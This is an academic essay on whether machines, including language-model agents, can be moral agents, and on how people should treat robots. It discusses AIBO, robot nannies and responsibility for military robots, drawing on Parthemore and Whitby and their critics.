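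Parthemore and Whitby's joint papers came out long before Semler's and don't reply to her, but one reply uses only premises they state. Semler's robot helps a stranger because it desires to do what is right. Parthemore and Whitby could ask what makes this desire the robot's own if nothing is ever at stake for it. Their argument would then rely on life where it was supposed to rely on consciousness, and it would be only as strong as the claim that having a stake in anything begins with self-preservation.

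### Can anyone check?

Tollon's main argument would get rid of inner requirements altogether. It is aimed at the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that an action is moral only if the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it, and that computers have none that are really theirs. Tollon answers with the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another person's mental states. We infer them from behaviour, and might be wrong. If moral agency required inner states that we could verify, we could not show that other humans were moral agents either. Tollon restated the argument in a later article, *Do others mind?*

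Tollon replaces inner states with a test adapted from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. An agent must interact with its surroundings, change its own state independently of human control, and adapt the rules by which it changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or harm. By this test, an email filter that learns its user's preferences counts as an agent, and a police dog that attacks an innocent person counts as a moral agent.

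Parthemore and Whitby have already published most of an answer to Tollon's objection, because they distinguish what makes something a moral agent from the grounds for calling it one. Intention is part of the definition of murder even though no court can observe a defendant's mind, and juries infer it as well as they can. Parthemore and Whitby likewise rely on behaviour as evidence. They could add, though they do not, that the objection does not apply to the life condition at all, because an engineer can examine a system to find out whether it produces its own parts and boundary.

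Tollon's argument for consistency is stronger. If a neighbour's behaviour is good enough evidence of a mind, we need a reason to discount the same behaviour in a machine. One reason is that the neighbour has a brain like ours and grew up as we did. That makes it safer to infer a mind in a human than in a machine, but it doesn't support flatly denying that machines have minds.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, reaches a similar conclusion from how people hold each other responsible. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match, and the friend resents it. According to Gogoshin, the resentment gives him a new reason to keep his next promise, because being resented is unpleasant, but this is not the reason why breaking the first one was wrong. Praise and blame therefore train behaviour, much as programming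 does, and people cannot use them to change or reliably detect the motives behind it. Praise and blame require the capacity to follow moral norms reliably. A robot with that capacity would be a responsible member of the moral community, and a stricter requirement would probably exclude many of its human members.

Parthemore and Whitby reject the starting point, since they require a moral agent to act for appropriate reasons as well as with good results. They do not discuss whether our practices can track reasons, but they could point out that we excuse accidents, punish planned killings more severely than reckless ones, and think less of a generous gift once we learn that the giver wanted a contract. We often misjudge motives, but we would hardly bother to ask about them if only behaviour counted. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow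 them, which would have the odd result that a lifelong swindler is not responsible for the swindles.

The philosophers in this debate may not be arguing about the same thing, as Behdadi and Munthe suggested in 2020 in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. They found the debate conceptually confused and "practically inert", and proposed asking instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume responsible participants.

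Some of these disagreements are only verbal. If an email filter deletes a message warning a patient about a dangerous drug, Tollon can call the filter the source of a moral harm and Parthemore and Whitby can say that nobody should blame it, without contradicting each other. But Parthemore and Whitby guard against this confusion by defining "moral agent" in terms of responsibility, and Semler uses the term in nearly the same way, so her disagreement with them is real. Tollon also has a real disagreement with them in arguing that a machine could be responsible even if punishment meant nothing to it. The practical question does not replace the theoretical one, because a hospital deciding whether to let software make treatment decisions will want to know whether the software could ever be responsible for them.

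### The language-model agents of 2026

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, take a view of recent AI systems that is close in spirit to the life condition. They argue that even basic agency means pursuing one's own ends in an environment, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food, whereas AI systems only optimise what people have specified. Full autonomy also requires setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options, and revising one's values on reflection. They compare current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and cannot question the values imposed on them. On their view, a language model that writes "I respect myself" has no self-respect.

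Formosa and colleagues describe language models as static systems that only react to prompts and do not adapt to new contexts. That description soon became outdated. As of late 2026, companies run these models as agents that work on a task for hours, test what they have made and change their plans when something fails. The claim about whose ends the models pursue has held up better, since a person or company still sets the task. Formosa and colleagues do not think consciousness decides whether something is a moral agent, and they allow that a future machine could have limited moral agency without conscious experience.

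Semler (2025), who argues that a machine could be a moral agent without consciousness, also doubts that anyone has built one. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, she argues that language models lack mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and that they have only a minimal level of the moral competence an agent needs.

Life is the requirement on Parthemore and Whitby's list that a language-model agent most clearly fails. It does not make its own chips or pay for its own electricity, and the company that runs it decides where the system begins and ends. Whether it is conscious is much harder to say. The model can use what it writes in its working text for later reasoning and action, which looks at least a little like access consciousness, but nobody knows how to tell whether it experiences anything.

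Artificial agents may not always fail the requirement of being alive. Because Maturana and Varela define life by organisation rather than material, an agent that rewrote its own code, repaired its own hardware and earned the money to keep running would come closer to meeting it. Few people would welcome such a machine, and its drive to keep itself going would be poor evidence that it could be trusted. Parthemore and Whitby can accept this because they ask what makes an agent responsible for its actions, and a dangerous agent can still be responsible for what it does.

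Parthemore and Whitby believe that only an agent meeting all five conditions can show the three signs of generalisation, flexibility and surprise. If a language-model agent seemed to show them without being alive, either that belief would be false or the machine would be imitating the signs.

Imitation is a serious possibility with language models. The signs come from research on animals, which don't learn to look startled from written descriptions of startled people. A language model has learned from an enormous number of such descriptions. If it writes that it is shocked by a nurse's cruelty, the sentence is weak evidence of shock, because the model would probably write it whether or not it was shocked. The other two signs are harder to imitate, at least when the case is unlike anything in the training data. The studies of moral hypocrisy and of reworded scenarios found that earlier models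 fell short on both, so those models were not a test of the belief.

A later model might act surprised when a nurse is cruel. Parthemore and Whitby could not then dismiss its behaviour as imitation just because the model is not alive. That would make it true by definition that a moral agent must be alive, and they say they are not stipulating this. They would need separate evidence that the behaviour is imitation. An investigator could check whether the surprise affects what the model does later, for instance whether it trusts the nurse less the next day, double-checks her instructions and warns a colleague, all unprompted.

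Semler's thesis opens with the case of TJ, an extraterrestrial who arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people, but whose inner workings scientists cannot yet explain. Semler asks whether our view of TJ should change if TJ's brain turned out to be made of gummy worms. Parthemore and Whitby could say that it should not, provided that the worms were part of a system that kept itself going. But suppose TJ spent years keeping promises and regretting mistakes, and we then found out that TJ was a probe whose makers had been replacing its worn-out parts all along. It is hard to believe that learning how TJ was maintained would show that TJ had never been responsible for anything.

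Parthemore and Whitby can agree, because they only ask anyone who claims that something lifeless is a moral agent to justify the claim. TJ's record would be a large part of that justification. No language model has a comparable record, and because these models easily reproduce human moral talk, the case for one would have to rest much more on its conduct than on its words.

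## How should people treat machines that are not moral agents?

Parthemore and Whitby use the term "moral stance" for treating a machine, in a limited way, as if it were a moral agent. They recommend taking this stance towards some everyday machines, but want people to resist taking it towards military robots.

### Whitby's questions for designers

The advice about everyday machines grew out of an earlier paper. Whitby (2008), in *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot*, started from research showing that people can become very abusive towards computers and robots, particularly those that seem human. Whitby expected robots to become common in homes and thought that designers had to take a position on three questions:

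- Is it acceptable to treat artifacts, especially humanlike ones, in ways that would be wrong if the victim were human?
- If so, how much violent or sexual "abuse" of an artificial agent should other people allow before they censure the abuser?
- Is it ethical for designers to try to "design out" abuse?

The last question is less obvious than the others. A designer could make a robot switch itself off when its owner hits it, or report him, but she would be using a product to control its buyer. Whitby wanted professional bodies to answer these questions and revise their codes urgently.

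People have continued to abuse robots. *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) mentions hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that somebody destroyed in Philadelphia, and Robovie, which people kicked and obstructed in public places.

Alan Dix, who studies how people interact with computers, replied to Whitby in the same journal. He considered four parties: the abuser, the robot, other people and the designer. Suppose a man beats a household robot in front of his daughter. He does not wrong the robot if it is not a moral patient, but he may frighten the girl and make himself crueller. The manufacturer may also have made the robot cry to increase sales. In Dix's reading, Whitby mainly asked whether abuse harms other people, directly or indirectly, and discussed the designer's responsibility only towards the end.

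Thimbleby (2008), in *Robot ethics? Not yet*, was more sceptical. He complained that science fiction portrays robots as human when real ones are machines, which makes robot ethics a seductive mix of fiction and reality. He wanted a rigorous framework for reasoning about the subject, including ways to find the framework's own flaws. This is a fair demand, but Robovie's designers had to decide how it should respond to a kick without waiting for philosophers to agree.

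### Kicking a robot dog

Parthemore and Whitby argue that abusing a machine can be wrong even if it harms nobody else. Their example is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony made from 1999 to 2006. They say that kicking your AIBO is immoral in a way that abusing your laptop is not, because the AIBO resembles a dog and it is wrong to kick dogs.

A machine can resemble a living thing in its appearance, its behaviour and the role people give it. Parthemore and Whitby think appearance usually matters least. An AIBO looks only superficially like a dog, but it behaves a little like one, and above all Sony sold it to fill a dog's place in the home. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (Sparrow, 2002) describes how other companies followed, marketing robot pets as toys and companions. Parthemore and Whitby condemn kicking an AIBO mainly because the kicker, or somebody else, might well have a relationship with it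 like the ones people have with dogs.

They think people can hardly help responding to machines in this way. Users of Eliza, the 1960s chatbot, had heartfelt conversations with it and were angry when someone interrupted them. Kismet, a robot head with an expressive face, drew emotional responses even from people who knew what tricks it used.

It is odd, however, to describe this as treating the AIBO as if it were a moral *agent*. A real dog is a moral patient, and we refrain from kicking it because it can suffer, so someone who treats an AIBO like a dog is treating it as if it were a patient. If she treated it as an agent, she would blame it for tripping her grandmother, which Parthemore and Whitby don't want. They use "moral stance" for two attitudes, consideration and blame. Their advice to be considerate to robot dogs and not to blame drones makes more sense if we separate the two.

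Parthemore and Whitby also call kicking an AIBO "intrinsically immoral", and say it is irrelevant whether people who do it go on to mistreat real dogs. This goes further than the argument Dix found in Whitby's earlier paper, and it is too strong. An engineer at Sony might kick an AIBO to test whether it can withstand rough handling by a toddler, and it's hard to see what she has done wrong. In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video of a man kicking its four-legged robot Spot to show that it could keep its balance. Many viewers called this cruel, but balance is a safety feature, and nothing suggests that the man enjoyed kicking the robot. Kicking a robot dog in a rage or for fun does seem wrong. Parthemore and Whitby could accept this correction, since they think that doing right depends on an agent's reasons as well as her actions.

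### Cruelty without a victim

Parthemore and Whitby set aside the old explanation that cruelty is habit-forming. Immanuel Kant thought that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but damages the humanity he owes to other people. Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, has applied the argument to machines. She gave people at a workshop small robot dinosaurs and told them to hit or damage the robots. The participants were clearly uncomfortable, although they knew the robots could not feel pain.

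Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, finds little evidence that harming robots makes people more violent. Darling points out that animal abuse and child abuse often occur together, but Sweeney replies that a general tendency to aggression could explain both. It is even harder to infer that people who harm robots will go on to harm living things, because we believe that a dog yelps from pain but don't believe this of a robot. Sweeney also cites a 2021 study suggesting that children don't carry the ways of talking they practise with artificial agents into conversations with people.

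Sweeney proposes thinking of a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. People leave a cinema in tears and laugh about it minutes later, and she expects distress at a robot's "pain" to fade in the same way. This comparison works better for a stranger watching a video than for someone who has come home to the same AIBO for ten years. But Sweeney mainly argues against giving robots moral or legal rights, which she fears would hold back useful robots in social care. She could be right to oppose those rights even if kicking an AIBO for fun is wrong.

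Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, offers a better explanation of how an act with no victim and no bad effects can be wrong. He avoids the argument from habit because researchers have disagreed for decades about whether violent games and pornography change behaviour. He asks instead what the act reveals about the person. A man who speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it has hurt nobody, yet many people would call his behaviour racist. Similarly, Sparrow argues that only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot.

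This explains why the engineer is innocent and the furious owner is not. It can also explain how thumping a frozen laptop differs from making a robot dog whimper for fun. Someone who thumps the laptop has lost his temper with a machine, while someone who torments the robot dog is enjoying the appearance of suffering. But Sparrow should be careful about inferring character from pleasure, since plenty of gentle people enjoy shooting characters in video games, probably for the challenge. Pleasure is evidence about a person's character only if he enjoys the suffering.

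Sparrow does not think that kindness to robots is a virtue. If a woman pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and gives it "treats", he sees nothing to admire. He argues that we judge a bungled murder attempt almost as harshly as a murder, but give much less credit to someone whose attempts to help could never have worked. To be virtuous, a person has to understand her situation, and there is nobody to benefit from the treats. On this view, people have a reason not to be cruel to a robot dog but no reason to be kind to it, so they owe it much less than they owe a real dog.

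These arguments leave open Whitby's second question, which was what other people should do about the abuser. In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Danaher makes a tentative case for using the criminal law in some extreme cases. He considers robots that simulate the victims of these crimes, and assumes that the robots have no moral status and that using them doesn't affect how anyone treats real people. He argues that using them would still be the kind of wrong that criminal law may properly regulate, though other considerations could outweigh this. But few people would want the police to deal with a man who kicks his AIBO. Even if an act is wrong in itself, the right response might range from mild disapproval to prosecution.

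### An experiment with a bullied robot

Bartneck and Keijsers tested whether people judge the abuse of a robot more leniently than the same abuse of a human. They used a 2019 spoof by the video studio Corridor Digital, in which people torment a humanoid robot while it tries to move boxes. The studio filmed a human actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so every scene existed in a human and a robot version.

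Each participant saw only one version. It had fourteen clips of abuse, from insults to kicks and gunfire, followed by two clips in which the victim fought back. Participants rated the behaviour in each clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7). Bartneck and Keijsers recruited 166 people online and excluded 39 who had seen the video before or thought it unrealistic.

The remaining 127 participants gave the abuse an average rating of 2.40 when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot. Both ratings fall between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", and the difference was not statistically significant. But when the victim fought back, participants rated the human's resistance 3.74 and the robot's identical resistance 2.99, because they saw the robot's response as more abusive.

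The first result does not show that people think abusing robots is as bad as abusing humans. A study of this size might not detect a small difference, and when the researchers included the participants they had excluded, the ratings were slightly more lenient when the victim was a robot. The researchers did not ask anyone to compare shooting a man with shooting a robot, or tell participants whether the robot could feel pain. Even if the public did think the two were equally bad, it could be mistaken.

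On the second result, Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve as much protection from harm as humans but have less right to defend themselves. They compare this with an earlier study in which children watched someone shut a protesting robot in a closet. Just over half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. People in both studies seem to have treated the robot roughly as a moral patient, as they might an animal, without giving it the rights of a person.

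### Lovers, companions and nannies

The roles that lead people to condemn cruelty to robots can cause problems even when nobody is cruel. Whitby argues in *Do You Want a Robot Lover?* that the widespread use of robots in intimate and caring roles would change society, even though someone who wants a robot lover may think it is nobody else's business. He wanted people to examine those changes before the robots arrived.

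Children are the people most affected by childcare robots, and they have the least say in their use. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey warned about companies developing robots to look after children. They were most worried about babies and young children spending nearly all their time with a robot, which could not respond to them well enough for healthy emotional attachment. Whitby's *Oversold, unregulated, and unethical* (2010) was one of several published replies.

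In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, their response to these replies, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) take up Whitby's suggestion that robot nannies might enter the home by stealth. Parents buy the robot with good intentions and may limit how long the child spends alone with it. Then one of them has to work late, which starts to happen every week, and the robot ends up bringing up the child without anyone having decided that it should. The Sharkeys came to think this more likely than manufacturers openly selling robots as substitute carers.

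Marketing has since changed as they expected. Jones (2018), in *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare*, recounts that the electronics company NEC announced a "Childcare Robot" in 2005, but companies later preferred to sell "companions" and "home robots". When Avatar Mind launched its iPal robot in 2016, the company's founder called it perfect for the few hours after a child gets home from school and before the parents get home from work. After criticism in the British press, the company removed a page about remote child monitoring from its English website, but the Chinese version stayed up for months longer. Since a robot that keeps a child company does not officially replace anybody, companies can use the new label to avoid the objection without answering it.

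Whitby thought that UK law was inadequate and that, without guidelines, commercial pressure would encourage unethical products. He asked professional bodies to write codes that would slow the manufacture of robot nannies until proper regulation was in place, and to stop manufacturers from putting all the blame on parents. The roboticist Javier Movellan thought the call for protection overzealous and recalled an early rule that a man with a red flag must walk in front of every motor vehicle. Wendell Wallach warned that rules written too early might interfere with progress and address problems that would disappear anyway. Professional codes are a reasonable answer to Wallach, because a profession can revise its code more easily than a parliament can repeal a law, but they offer less protection against commercial pressure, since a company can hire people who ignore them.

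Jones noted in 2018 that the industry was too young to provide direct evidence of benefit or harm. Companion chatbots have since made arrival by stealth, the scenario Whitby described, easier, because a child with a phone can use one without a parent buying a robot. They also test the theory of the moral stance. A chatbot sold as a girlfriend has no body, but it resembles a person in its conversation and above all in its role. By Parthemore and Whitby's reasoning, tormenting it for fun would be wrong in the same way as kicking an AIBO.

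### Military robots and the computer as an excuse

Parthemore and Whitby give the opposite advice about robots on the battlefield. Engineers often call a weapon "autonomous" when they mean only that nobody is directly controlling it. Philosophers usually mean something much closer to moral agency, including self-awareness. When people confuse the two meanings, they are tempted to blame the robot. Journalists encourage this when they write that a drone killed someone, rather than that a soldier killed someone with a drone.

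Parthemore and Whitby imagine an "autonomous" robot that malfunctions and kills a dozen civilians. They insist that the robot is not even partly responsible. People should decide as explicitly as possible, ideally in advance, how to divide responsibility among the operator, the manufacturer, the officers who give orders on the battlefield and those above them. Deciding in advance matters because after the killings, each of them will have a reason to blame someone else or the machine.

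They also claim that abusing a military robot is roughly as bad as abusing a laptop, because a military robot, unlike an AIBO, does not resemble a human or an animal. This is hard to reconcile with their account of resemblance, since they say that a machine's role matters more than its looks, and they mention soldiers who bond with military robots in combat. If a bomb-disposal robot has become something like the squad's dog, kicking it for fun should be wrong for the same reason as kicking an AIBO. They can accept this, because being considerate towards a robot doesn't require anyone to blame it for a death.

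The problem also arises outside war. In 2012 Whitby was drafting a policy for BCS, the British professional body for computing, that condemned the use of computers as an excuse for human failings. Most people have heard a milder form of this excuse, such as a clerk saying that the system won't allow a refund, even though people chose the system and its rules and could change them.

Whitby also helped to write the "Principles of Robotics", five rules for people who design, sell and use robots, for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research. Under the principles, humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. *The design and deployment of ethically aligned intelligent systems* (2019), a forum post from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, links the principles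 to a worry about company law, which is that if a robot could be legally responsible, the company behind it could not be liable, let alone the people who designed it. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), the roboticist Alan Winfield similarly calls ethics for the humans who make and use robots much more pressing than ethics for the robots themselves.

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, disputes the claims about robots that underlie the principles, such as that they are "just tools". The AIBO example seems to support Prescott, since people don't think it cruel to kick a toolbox. But a robot can legally be a product even if its owner regards it as a pet, and the principles need only that legal status to keep responsibility with people.

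Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2012) discuss a harder case in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, which appeared in the same volume as Parthemore and Whitby's paper. They respond to Sparrow's earlier argument about future robots that choose their own goals but cannot suffer. If such a robot massacred surrendering soldiers, blaming it would be pointless because nobody could punish it in any meaningful way, and blaming a person who did not control it would be unfair. But the rules of war require someone to be responsible, so Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such robots.

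Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president or senior commander could freely agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and compare it to that of a ship's captain, who is responsible for the crew's conduct even without having caused it. That person would also get the credit when the robots did well. If nobody were willing to accept this responsibility, nobody should deploy the robots.

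Champagne and Tonkens accept that people can always be responsible for the military robots that existed in 2012, so they don't contradict Parthemore and Whitby about those. Both pairs want to name the responsible people before anything goes wrong. But Parthemore and Whitby divide responsibility among everyone involved, while Champagne and Tonkens rest most of it on one person's consent. Consent can make someone liable to punishment, much as an insurer agrees to pay for fires it did not start, but it is less clear that consent can make her blameworthy. If she was reckless in sending the robots out, she is to blame whether or not she signed anything. If she took every reasonable precaution, she may have done nothing wrong, even though her signature gives the victims someone to punish. Her signature could even give others an excuse of the kind Whitby wanted to condemn. A manufacturer that had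 sold faulty targeting software could point to the general who had agreed to take the blame.
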